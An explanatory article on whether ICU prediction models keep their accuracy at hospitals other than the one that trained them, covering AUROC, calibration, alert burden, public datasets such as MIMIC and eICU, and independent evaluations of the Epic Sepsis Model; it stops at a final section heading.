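# Do hospital AI models work outside the hospital that trained them? Evidence, public intensive-care datasets and the limits on sharing records

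## What does it mean for a hospital AI model to generalise, and how is that measured?

A hospital's electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file of a patient's measurements, test results, treatments and notes. Researchers and companies use past records to build prediction models, which estimate how likely a patient is to die, develop sepsis (organ failure brought on by infection) or lose kidney function within a set time. Much of this work concerns the intensive care unit (ICU), the ward for the most seriously ill patients, where staff take measurements most often. In *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025) counted 572 studies that had built such models for ICU patients by late 2023, about nine in ten of them from 2018 or later.

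A model generalises if its predictions remain accurate for patients whose records were not used to build it. These may be new patients at the training site, the hospital whose records built the model, or patients at a target site, another hospital that wants to use it. Generalising to a target site is harder because its patients, laboratories and record software may be different. Generalisation is assessed with several measures, and a model often does well on some and poorly on others. For example, it can rank a target site's patients well by risk but misstate the size of those risks and produce mostly false alerts.

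### From hourly measurements to a risk

Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, is a convenient example. It develops in about half of ICU stays (Hourani, Jakubowska and Małyszko, 2026, *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time*). Doctors diagnose it by the 2012 criteria of KDIGO, an international body that writes kidney guidelines. One sign is a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or to 1.5 times its recent level within seven days. The other is low urine output. Both tend to appear after the damage has begun, so a warning up to 48 hours ahead would give doctors time to stop a drug that harms the kidneys or to correct low blood pressure.

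A model for this task starts from a table with one row per hour and one column per measurement. *Prospective and external evaluation of an AI model* (Alfieri, Zappalà and colleagues, 2026) describes a real model, whose table has columns for heart rate, blood pressure, urine output and seven laboratory tests. The software keeps the last vital sign recorded in each hour and fills gaps by carrying old values forward, for up to 12 hours for vital signs and up to four days for laboratory tests. Every hour, an algorithm that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees uses the recent rows to calculate the patient's risk of moderate or severe injury within 24 hours (the example here uses 48), as a number between 0 and 1. If the risk passes a threshold the developers have chosen, the system alerts the staff.

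Developers build the model by running the algorithm on past patients whose outcomes they know and adjusting it until its predicted risks fit those recorded outcomes, called labels. Labels depend on agreed definitions, which can change. A 2026 draft guideline on KDIGO's *acute kidney injury* page expands the definition to include biomarkers of structural damage, so models built on the 2012 criteria may soon predict something slightly different from what doctors diagnose.

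### Alerts, and why they depend on how common the outcome is

At a given threshold, sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome for whom the model raises an alert, and specificity is the share of patients without the outcome for whom it raises none. Both measures group patients by outcome, which staff don't yet know when they see an alert. A nurse looking at an alert therefore needs the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of alerts that turn out to be right.

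Suppose the kidney model has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and two hospitals each run it on 1,000 patients.

| | 10% develop kidney injury | 2% develop kidney injury |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with the injury | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts (80% of these) | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without the injury | 900 | 980 |
| False alerts (20% of these) | 180 | 196 |
| PPV | 80 of 260, or 31% | 16 of 212, or 8% |

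Both columns describe the same model. The second hospital has fewer cases to find and slightly more unaffected patients to flag by mistake, so its staff see about 12 false alerts for every correct one, compared with just over two at the first. This calculation simplifies real hospitals by holding sensitivity and specificity fixed. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, notes that in reviews of diagnostic models both measures vary with how common the disease is.

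### Ranking

Because sensitivity and specificity change with the threshold, most papers lead with a measure that needs none. Pick at random one patient who has the outcome and one who does not. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives the higher risk to the first. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a plot of sensitivity against the false-alert rate at every threshold.)

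A model can have a high AUROC and still miss many cases. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the best-known kidney model from the records of 703,782 US veterans. The review *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Clinical Decision Better?* reports that the model had an AUROC of 0.921 at 48 hours. It caught 55.8% of kidney-injury episodes, and Hourani and colleagues add that it gave two false alerts for each true one.

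Some researchers therefore prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) when the outcome is rare. Precision is another name for PPV and recall another name for sensitivity, so the curve plots how many alerts are right against how many cases the model catches. The trouble is that AUPRC depends on how common the outcome is. A model with no skill scores an AUPRC equal to the outcome's frequency, so a value of 0.4 means more at a hospital with 10% kidney injury than at one with 20%. Two of the hospitals where Alfieri and colleagues ran their model show the effect. In Turin, where about 10% of patients had the injury, the AUROC was 0.96 and the AUPRC 0.45. In Tarragona, with 20%, the AUROC was only 0.82, yet the AUPRC was 0.43, almost the same. (The two groups had just 10 and 23 cases, so none of these figures is precise.)

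Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, advise against AUPRC for this reason among others, and defend AUROC as a clean measure of ranking. They seem right about AUROC, but ranking is a limited measure of performance. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* compared three neural networks on records from two Korean hospitals and one in Boston, in a simulation that repeated the prediction every 12 hours. The network with the highest AUROC, 0.961, had the worst alert burden, and staff would have had to check between 18 and 564 alerts to find one real case. With a network whose AUROC was 0.924, staff would have had to check about two. In a 2019 sepsis-prediction contest that Rockenschaub and colleagues discuss, AUROC fell only mildly at a new hospital, while a score that rewarded well-timed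 alerts fell below the score for making no predictions.

### Risks that are wrong although the ranking is right

AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. Van Calster and colleagues give the extreme example of dividing every risk by 100. A woman who almost certainly has cancer then gets a risk of under 1%, but the AUROC does not change. The division does destroy the model's calibration. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20% have the outcome.

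The usual check of calibration is a plot of observed frequency against predicted risk. Two numbers summarise most of the plot. The ratio of observed to expected cases shows whether predicted risks are too low or too high on average. The calibration slope, ideally 1, shows whether they are too spread out (below 1) or too bunched together (above 1). A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In a worked example in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024), a model of death after a heart attack predicted the total number of deaths among 38,642 patients to within about 1%, but its slope was 0.72 because patients with high predicted risks died much less often than predicted.

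Good ranking with poor calibration is also common in practice. When Van Calster and colleagues tested a model for ovarian tumours on 894 new patients, its AUROC was 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it had predicted. Such errors matter when alerts depend on a risk threshold. Suppose the kidney model alerts at a predicted risk of 12.5%, and in a new hospital it predicts half the true risk. A patient whose true risk is 20% then gets a prediction of 10% and no alert, even though the model has ranked her correctly.

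Net benefit combines correct and false alerts at a given threshold into one score. It counts the correct alerts, subtracts the false ones multiplied by *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the threshold, and divides the result by the number of predictions. A hospital that acts at 12.5% is willing to accept seven false alerts for one correct one, so each false alert subtracts a seventh of a correct alert. The kidney model of Hourani and colleagues scored 0.088 at that threshold in hospitals new to it, equivalent to 8.8 correct alerts per 100 predictions with no false ones. Alerting on everybody would have scored 0.019, and alerting on nobody scores zero by definition. Of all these measures, net benefit comes closest to what a hospital wants to know, but it depends on someone having thought about the threshold.

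### Whose records: internal, temporal, external and local validation

All of these measures look too good if developers compute them on the patients who supplied the training data. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) repeatedly fitted a model of death after injury to random subsets of a trial with 20,207 patients, and added ten predictors that were pure noise. The model's true AUROC was about 0.815, but with small subsets, its AUROC on the training patients ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

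Internal validation tests a model on held-out patients from the same hospitals. Developers usually split the patients into five or ten groups, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until each group has been the test group. This guards against a model that has memorised its training patients, but it cannot reveal one that relies on practices specific to one hospital, because the held-out patients were treated there too.

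Temporal validation tests the model on the same hospital's patients from a different period, usually a later one. External validation tests it on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, also count a later period as external, whereas Rockenschaub and colleagues require a different hospital. The stricter definition is better for judging whether a model works elsewhere, because a later year at the same hospital usually has the same laboratory and software and many of the same staff.

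Researchers who do these tests on ICU patients mostly use two public sources. MIMIC is a series of datasets from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. eICU covers ICU stays at about 200 hospitals across the United States.

Hourani and colleagues used both in a study with three kinds of validation. They trained a 24-hour kidney model on MIMIC patients up to 2019 and on eICU hospitals in the Midwest, West and South. The AUROC was 0.88 in internal validation, 0.84 for Boston patients from 2020 to 2022, and 0.82 for seven eICU hospitals in the Northeast. Calibration was close to ideal for the later Boston patients, but in the Northeast the predicted risks were too low. The true odds there were about 1.4 times the predicted ones, so a patient with a predicted risk of 10% had an actual risk of nearly 14%. Recalibration, which adjusts the risks without retraining the model,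 removed most of the error. The Northeast test is external by the strict definition, but it was a fairly easy one because those hospitals' records came from the same dataset, in the same format, as much of the training data.

Local validation tests a model on the records of the hospital that intends to use it. *Predicting readmission or death after discharge from the ICU* (De Hond, Kant and colleagues, 2023) reports a local validation of Pacmed Critical at Leiden University Medical Center. Pacmed Critical is a certified commercial tool, built on records from Amsterdam, that estimates a patient's risk of dying or returning to the ICU within a week of leaving it. The test was also another external validation of the tool, but a good result in a third city could not have replaced it for Leiden. Performance varies so much between places and periods that Collins and colleagues object to calling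 any model "validated" without saying where and for whom.

### Why a lower AUROC can come from the patients

A model's AUROC may fall at a new hospital just because the patients there are harder to tell apart, so a fall does not prove that the model relied on something false. Twelve invented patients and the risks that the kidney model gives them can illustrate this.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Kidney injury? |
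| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | yes |
| B | 70% | no |
| C | 60% | yes |
| D | 40% | no |
| E | 30% | yes |
| F | 20% | no |
| G to L (six patients) | 1% each | no |

The first hospital treats all twelve patients in its ICU. Three have the injury and nine do not, which gives 27 pairs of one patient with the injury and one without. The model ranks 24 of these pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 24/27, or 0.89. Its three mistakes are ranking B above C, B above E and D above E. The second hospital sends stable patients like G to L to an ordinary ward, so its ICU holds only A to F. That leaves nine pairs, including the same three mistakes, and the AUROC falls to 6/9, or 0.67, even though each patient's predicted risk is unchanged. Calibration on average is no worse, because the predicted risks add up to about three cases in both hospitals, and both have three.

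A hospital's case mix is the make-up of its patients by age, illness and severity. Van Amsterdam offers a theory of which performance measure should change when the case mix changes. A prognostic model predicts a future outcome from its causes, such as a heart attack from age and cholesterol. If two hospitals differ only in how common those causes are, patients with the same characteristics face the same risk in both, so the model's AUROC should change but its calibration should not. A diagnostic model infers a disease from its symptoms. If the hospitals differ only in how common the disease is, calibration should worsen while AUROC stays the same.

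He checked part of this against 1,170 published validations of heart-disease models, and the change in AUROC did vary about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. But only 16 of those validations concerned diagnostic models, and the data included no usable calibration results, so he could not test the half of the theory that concerns calibration. A kidney-injury model doesn't fit neatly into either type, because age and low blood pressure help to cause the injury, while a slowly rising creatinine level is often its first effect. For such a model, there is no strong reason to expect either AUROC or calibration to stay the same.

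To tell whether a model performs poorly at a new hospital because of the model itself or because the patients there are hard to rank, Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend training a second model on that hospital's own records and comparing how well the two rank the same patients. If the second model does no better, the patients are probably hard to rank. At Leiden, the Amsterdam tool had an AUROC of 0.72, and a version that de Hond and colleagues retrained on Leiden's earlier records reached 0.79 on the same patients. The retrained version used a slightly different set of measurements, so the comparison is not exact, but Leiden's patients were evidently easier to rank than the original tool's score suggested.

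## How much accuracy do research models lose at a new hospital?

Researchers have tested only a minority of ICU models outside the hospitals that supplied the training data, a step called external validation. Rockenschaub and colleagues found it in 84 of 572 studies (14.7%). The share rose from 2 of 28 studies in 2018 to 32 of 134 in 2022. Reviews of single conditions give figures between about an eighth and just over a third. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a 2025 review of ICU kidney models, found external validation in a third of its studies. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026) found it in 27 of 75 studies of ICU patients with sepsis, and only three of the 75 followed new patients instead of using old records. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* (2026) found that 11 of 84 studies built a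 model and tested it both internally and externally.

Where researchers did test a model at a new hospital, its AUROC was on average 0.037 lower than in internal validation. Under the statistical model used, there is a 95% probability that the true average loss lies between 0.027 and 0.052 (the 95% credible interval). Given 1,000 pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without, a model with an AUROC of 0.85 ranks 150 pairs in the wrong order. After an average loss, it ranks 187 wrongly, about a quarter more. This loss is moderate, and smaller than Rockenschaub and colleagues had expected from earlier studies.

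The review included models that use routine structured data to predict deterioration within seven days, and excluded those that needed images or free-text notes. It compared the internal and external AUROC of the algorithm with the best internal result in each study. This choice probably exaggerates the loss a little, because the best internal result is partly due to chance. However, models that nobody has tested elsewhere could lose more than 0.037, because teams that plan an external test may build more robust models to begin with.

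### What the average hides

Individual results in the review ranged from an AUROC gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391, which would take even a perfect model down to 0.61. They varied far more than chance would produce. The AUROC fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%.

If nearly half of the results were losses above 0.05, the median result must have been a loss of almost 0.05, which is larger than the reported average of 0.037. The averaging method probably explains the difference. Rockenschaub and colleagues saw that a few results were extreme, so they used a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails that gives outliers little influence. This is a sensible way to describe a typical study, but the average mostly leaves out the outliers, which should most concern a hospital choosing a model.

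The average also mixes models of death, sepsis, kidney injury, respiratory failure and circulatory failure. The review found no sign that models of death transfer best, even though every hospital records death in much the same way, while researchers have to infer sepsis or kidney injury from other data. The estimated difference between models of death and the rest was 0.003, with an interval of roughly 0.02 in either direction. An advantage of 0.02 would be more than half of the average loss, so the question is still open.

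Results vary almost as much among models that predict the same outcome. In *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, Bakhit, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 models that predict kidney injury 24 or 48 hours ahead. Seven had both an internal and an external AUROC. For the model by Hourani and colleagues, AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.82 in the US Northeast. The other six are shown below.

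| Patients and data | Internal AUROC | External AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adult ICU; China, US, Netherlands | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Children in hospital; China | 0.851 | 0.869 |
| Adults in hospital; China | 0.85 | 0.74 to 0.81 (five tests) |
| Adult ICU; Taiwan | 0.911 | 0.760 to 0.865 (four sites) |
| Adults in hospital; China | 0.936 | 0.823 to 0.833 |
| Adult ICU; China and US | 0.720 | 0.577 (eICU), 0.798 (a Chinese hospital) |

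The model in the last row lost 0.14 in one place and gained 0.08 in another. Its average external loss, about 0.03, is close to the figure for ICU models in general but doesn't match the result in either place.

The first two rows show that models do not always lose accuracy at a new hospital. The model itself is the same at both sites, so a large rise in its AUROC probably means the patients at the new hospital are easier to rank. Rockenschaub and colleagues treat such a rise as evidence that the two groups of patients are not comparable. The children's model gained only 0.018, and its external group was small, so chance could explain the gain.

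In the 2025 review of ICU kidney models, AUROC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 in studies that reported it for both the training hospital and a new one. Three of the six models in the table lost between 0.04 and 0.15, depending on the hospital.

### Moving models between two hospitals

Published studies differ in their methods as well as their hospitals, which makes it hard to tell what causes a loss of accuracy. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) kept the method fixed by training the same six types of model at each of two hospitals and testing each model at the other. They used 94,458 records from a Boston hospital, obtained through MIMIC-IV, and data on 25,062 patients from the university hospital in Dresden, whose private dataset they call EUH. They converted both datasets to common units and gave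 every model the same 28 routine measurements.

The models used data from a patient's first 24 hours in the ICU to predict whether the patient would die there and whether the stay would last at least seven days. They used data from the last 24 hours to predict whether the patient would return to the ICU within 72 hours of leaving.

The team measured loss in two ways. The model-specific loss is the difference between a model's AUROC at its own hospital and at the new one. The comparative loss is the difference between a model's AUROC at the new hospital and that of the best imported model there. This second measure is useful because a model that started high enough can lose a lot and still be the best one to import. The table lists the model-specific losses in AUROC points (one point is 0.01), from the type of model that lost least to the type that lost most.

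| Task | Boston model in Dresden | Dresden model in Boston |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death in the ICU | 6.1 to 10.2 | 6.5 to 11.5 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 15.0 to 20.1 | 0.8 to 8.9 |
| Return within 72 hours | 4.3 to 9.2 | 1.2 to 9.6 |

For death, even the smallest loss is well above the average of 3.7 points in the systematic review. Case mix cannot explain much of this loss. The best models trained on each hospital's own records had AUROCs of about 0.90 in Dresden and 0.89 in Boston, so patients were about equally easy to rank by risk in both places.

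The model-specific losses for length of stay look very lopsided, partly because long stays were harder to predict in Dresden whoever built the model. The best local AUROC was 0.737 in Dresden and 0.784 in Boston. This difference alone lowers the score of a model moved to Dresden and raises the score of one moved to Boston. Comparing an imported model with the best local one is fairer. On that comparison, the best Boston model fell at least 10 points short in Dresden, and the best Dresden model fell at least 5 points short in Boston. Transfer to Dresden was still worse, but the model-specific loss of 0.8 points understates how far Dresden models fell short in Boston.

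Bohlen and colleagues call readmission the most consistently generalisable of the three tasks. This seems generous, because the best local models reached an AUROC of only about 0.64 and so had little accuracy to lose. The Boston model that dropped by 9.2 points ended up at 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

More flexible models generally lost more accuracy. Logistic regression, which adds up the measurements with fixed weights, had the smallest model-specific losses overall, and neural networks were among the worst on every task. For predicting death, the best model to import in both directions was one of intermediate complexity that fits a separate curve to each measurement and adds the curves up. This evidence comes from one pair of hospitals, but it suggests that a developer who picks the algorithm with the highest internal AUROC may get one that transfers badly.

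Accuracy losses between public American datasets can be much smaller. In *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, Jagd, DeVries and Winther (2025) trained the same neural-network design separately on three datasets to predict death, then tested each trained network on all three. The network trained on MIMIC-IV lost 1.0 to 1.8 points on the other two datasets, while the one trained on MIMIC-III, an older dataset, lost 4.1 to 4.8 points.

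One of those tests used older and newer records from the same hospital, since MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV both come from Beth Israel Deaconess. Jagd and colleagues used MIMIC-III records from 2001 to 2008 and MIMIC-IV records from 2008 to 2019. The network trained on MIMIC-III lost at least four points on the later patients, about as much as it lost on eICU's 208 hospitals. It was also trained on the fewest admissions (27,000, against 73,000 in MIMIC-IV), so the age of the data may not fully explain the loss.

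### Sepsis, where the loss depends on how one counts

A sepsis model typically makes a new prediction every hour, so researchers must choose which hours to score. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) shows how much that choice matters. A German team took a neural network built on MIMIC-IV, a dataset from Boston, and applied it unchanged to 40,132 stays in eight ICUs at the Charité hospital in Berlin. They scored every hour of every stay by whether sepsis began within the next six hours. The AUROC fell by 0.17, from 0.84 in Boston to 0.67 in Berlin.

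The team then scored the same network in other ways. With a single prediction per patient, six hours before sepsis began or six hours before the end of the record, the Berlin AUROC dropped to 0.61 while the Boston one rose slightly, so the loss was above 0.2. In another version, they went back to scoring every hour but shortened the records of patients without sepsis to about the same length as those of patients who developed it. This removed many easy hours just before discharge, when patients are stable. The Boston AUROC fell by 0.06, the Berlin one hardly changed, and the loss shrank to 0.11. Two papers that report losses of 0.11 and 0.2 for sepsis may therefore be describing equally robust models.

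Alarm rates are easier to interpret. At 80% sensitivity, patients without sepsis set off 0.25 alarms an hour in Boston and 0.55 in Berlin, or about one every four hours compared with one every two. Muting the system for four hours after each alarm cut the rates to 0.06 and 0.14, still more than twice as high in Berlin. Some of the gap may come from the labels, because the Berlin data contained no microbiology culture results and the team had to infer infection from at least three days of antibiotics.

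Accuracy fell more in Berlin than in most other tests. In earlier work, models trained on MIMIC-IV lost 0.07 in AUROC on a Swiss dataset, 0.09 on one from Amsterdam and 0.10 on eICU. The largest loss was on eICU, which comes from American hospitals, as MIMIC-IV does, so a hospital cannot assume that a model from its own country will lose less accuracy than a foreign one.

*A methodological systematic review of validation and performance* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across 91 studies of sepsis models that make repeated predictions. The median AUROC was 0.886 for predictions six hours before sepsis began, and 0.783 in external validation that scored the whole stay. The two medians come from different studies, so the gap doesn't measure any one model's loss, and it reflects both the change of hospital and the extra hours scored. The review also collected results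 on a utility score that rewards well-timed alerts, like the one in the 2019 sepsis contest. The median utility was 0.381 in internal validation and −0.164 in external validation. A system that never raises an alert scores zero, so the typical model did worse at a new hospital than having no alerts at all, even though an AUROC of 0.783 seems respectable.

### Two scores for the same patient

AUROC compares patients with one another, but a doctor at the bedside often wants to know whether one patient is getting better or worse. In *Learning a Continuous Sepsis Severity Score Without Hour-by-Hour Supervision*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models from two hospital systems give the same answer to that question, using data from 29,116 sepsis patients from Boston and 7,691 from Emory Healthcare in Georgia.

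The researchers trained neural networks to turn 43 routine variables into a severity score for each hour. The hours had no severity labels, so the networks learned from pairs of stays, one ending in survival and one in death, to give the survivor the lower total score. The researchers trained 20 networks at each of the two sites and averaged each site's scores. They then used both averages to score the same held-out patients every hour, for up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis.

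For each patient, the team calculated the rank correlation between the two series of scores. A value of 1 means both scores rank the patient's hours in the same order of severity, 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. The median was 0.54 for the Boston patients and 0.59 for the Emory patients. When the team compared two groups of ten networks from the same site's 20, the medians were 0.92 and 0.90, so chance differences in training explain little of the disagreement. The correlation was negative in 14.2% of Boston patients and 12.7% of Emory patients, so for them one score tended to rise while the other fell. No record of the true hourly severity exists, so we cannot tell which score was right.

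AUROC can completely miss differences in how models' scores change over time. Suppose one model's score for a patient rises from 3 to 7 over a day, while another model's score falls from 7 to 3. Both scores average 5, so an AUROC calculated from daily averages doesn't distinguish between the models, even though the first shows the patient getting worse and the second shows the patient improving.

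Even with one score per patient, two models with the same AUROC can disagree about individual patients. AUROC only compares patients who died with patients who survived, so two models can rank the survivors quite differently and still have the same AUROC. Zhu and colleagues found something similar within Emory's own data. Their severity score had an AUROC of 0.765 for death, and a conventional network trained directly on deaths had 0.768, but the correlation between the two was only 0.43.

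### Good ranking, wrong risks

Most of the evidence on lost accuracy concerns ranking, because researchers report AUROC. The clearest evidence on calibration comes from older and simpler models. In *External Validation of Mortality Prediction Models for Critical Illness Reveals Preserved Discrimination*, Cox, Wiersema and colleagues (2023) set out to test 43 models that predict death in critically ill patients, using two groups of 1,075 and 2,901 patients from earlier studies. Only 11 models could be tested, because the others lacked enough published detail to be rebuilt or used variables missing from the patient data. The 11 included APACHE II, APACHE IV and SAPS II, well-known scores that ICUs use to grade severity of illness.

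The AUROCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.83, and those three scores had the highest. "Preserved discrimination" describes the best models fairly but overstates how well the worst performed. Calibration was poor in most of the models. The team recalibrated them on the smaller group and tested them on the larger one, where calibration improved to at least moderate. Since a correction learned from one group of patients also helped in another, the original errors must have been partly the same in both, as one would expect if the models were simply out of date.

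It is hard to say whether newer machine-learning models have the same problem, because few teams check. Of the 13 kidney models Bakhit and colleagues reviewed, only two had a formal calibration assessment. One was well calibrated at every hospital, and the other overestimated risk.

A model with a respectable external AUROC can still give many false alerts. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) describes a model that predicts death in hospital among neurocritical-care patients, who have conditions such as stroke or brain injury. On eICU patients its AUROC was 0.801. At the chosen threshold it flagged 72.8% of the patients who died, but 69.7% of all the patients it flagged survived to discharge. A false prediction of death is more serious than a false alert about kidney injury, which takes up some staff time, because it could influence a decision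 to limit treatment. The paper advises against using the threshold alone for that decision.

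## What did independent checks of sepsis alerts in use find?

Few research models reach patients, but many hospitals already run prediction tools that come with their record software. The best known is the Epic Sepsis Model. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care. Its maker, Epic Systems, supplies the record software for about two-fifths of the US inpatient market.

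Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model is a penalised logistic regression, which keeps the weights small during training to avoid fitting quirks of the training data. Epic built it on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score reaches the hospital's chosen threshold. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8 and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

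### The first test at Michigan

In 2021 a University of Michigan team published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital, where its AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the 2,552 with sepsis. Malcom reports in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check eight patients to find one case, even if they looked only at each patient's first alert. Doctors had given timely antibiotics to most of the sepsis patients the model caught, and only 183 had not received them in time.

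Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would use a higher one. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Those patients count in the model's favour, but finding them took alerts in 6,971 stays, or 38 for each patient. The argument about thresholds is weaker, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold and a higher one would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds already missed.

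Epic later faced the opposite complaint when researchers compared its model with three simple bedside scores at five hospitals. According to TechTarget, they found that the model was more accurate at high thresholds but that its alerts came too late to be of much use. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that the researchers' threshold was several points higher than most of its customers used, and that a lower one would give earlier alerts. Each of Epic's two replies is reasonable by itself, but together they suggest that the first version had no threshold that gave both early warnings and few false ones.

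Nurses at Michigan reported too many alerts before the researchers published anything. In response, the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* offers two explanations. The model may have become less accurate on a new kind of patient, or the alerts may have been accurate but too numerous for stretched staff to handle, since over a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave died or needed intensive care.

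### When does sepsis begin?

Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures comes from a disagreement about what the model should predict. No single test shows whether a patient has sepsis, so developers infer it from the patient's record. Epic counted patients whose hospitals had billed for sepsis, and it dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that hospitals bill differently and that clinicians miss cases. In his view, Epic's model predicts whether and when clinicians will recognise sepsis.

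The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Medicare, the federal insurance programme, and ignored scores from after sepsis had begun. Singh told Malcom that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes alone are too imprecise to be useful to a hospital. A test at a different hospital, cited by Dutta and colleagues, fits his account. The first version reached an AUROC of 0.83 there when the researchers identified sepsis by diagnosis codes, though the difference in hospital may also have contributed to the higher figure.

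In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues isolated the effect of timing. They used the same 77,582 stays at one Michigan hospital from 2018 to 2020 and the same definition of sepsis throughout. They changed only which of the model's scores they counted, taking the highest score in each stay up to a cut-off time.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
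| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Those before the criteria and before any order suggesting that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row counts alerts in the model's favor even when the patient already had sepsis. The last row comes closest to measuring whether the model told staff anything new, and there it ranked patients no better than chance. The orders counted were for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis). In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. The model's first version also used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already begun treatment.

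Reliance on doctors' behaviour probably explains only part of this fall. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. The record holds little information so early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. The AUROC fell by 0.15 for Epic's model and by 0.09 for the simple one, so reliance on doctors' behaviour perhaps explains the remaining 0.06.

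### Worse where patients are sicker

A 2023 study by researchers from Michigan, Oregon and Washington University compared how the first version of Epic's sepsis model performed at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients, and that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severe cases.

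Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) got the results for each hospital from the researchers and published them in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. The AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at both hospitals where fewer than 5% did. The pattern is much less clear in between, with an AUROC of 0.60 at a hospital with 6.5% sepsis and 0.70 at one with 8.2%. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the effect of sepsis rates from that of cancer or multiple illness.

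### Epic's other tools

Patel and colleagues at Northwell Health, a New York hospital system, looked for every independent test of Epic's prediction tools published between January 2018 and August 2025. They found 22 studies covering 34 sites and more than 2.3 million patients. The table compares their results with Epic's own. Where there were several studies, the independent AUROC is a pooled average.

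| What the tool predicts | Independent studies | Epic's AUROC | Independent AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transfer to intensive care or death on a ward | 7 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 3 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death, to prompt end-of-life planning | 3 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Death in hospital among ICU patients | 1 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

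The sepsis model fell unusually far short of Epic's claims, while the tools for deterioration and ICU death did about as well as Epic had said. Some of the other gaps have explanations other than a poor model. Two of the three end-of-life studies included only cancer patients, who are hard to rank by risk because they are all at fairly high risk. The third study, of 215,731 older adults, found an AUROC of 0.82.

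The pooled figure for sepsis comes from three studies, the two from Michigan and the nine-hospital comparison. The Michigan studies used the same hospital in overlapping years, so many stays were probably counted twice, and the figure rests on less evidence than it appears to. The average is also a poor guide to any one hospital, because chance explains less than 1% of the variation between the results. A hospital considering the first version could have expected performance anywhere from almost useless to moderately good.

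Epic responded in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies had tested first-generation models. It said its current sepsis model can be adapted to each hospital and had been "independently validated across four health systems". Both statements are accurate, but by Epic's own count in August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still running the first version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had the second.

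### The second version, trained on each hospital's own patients

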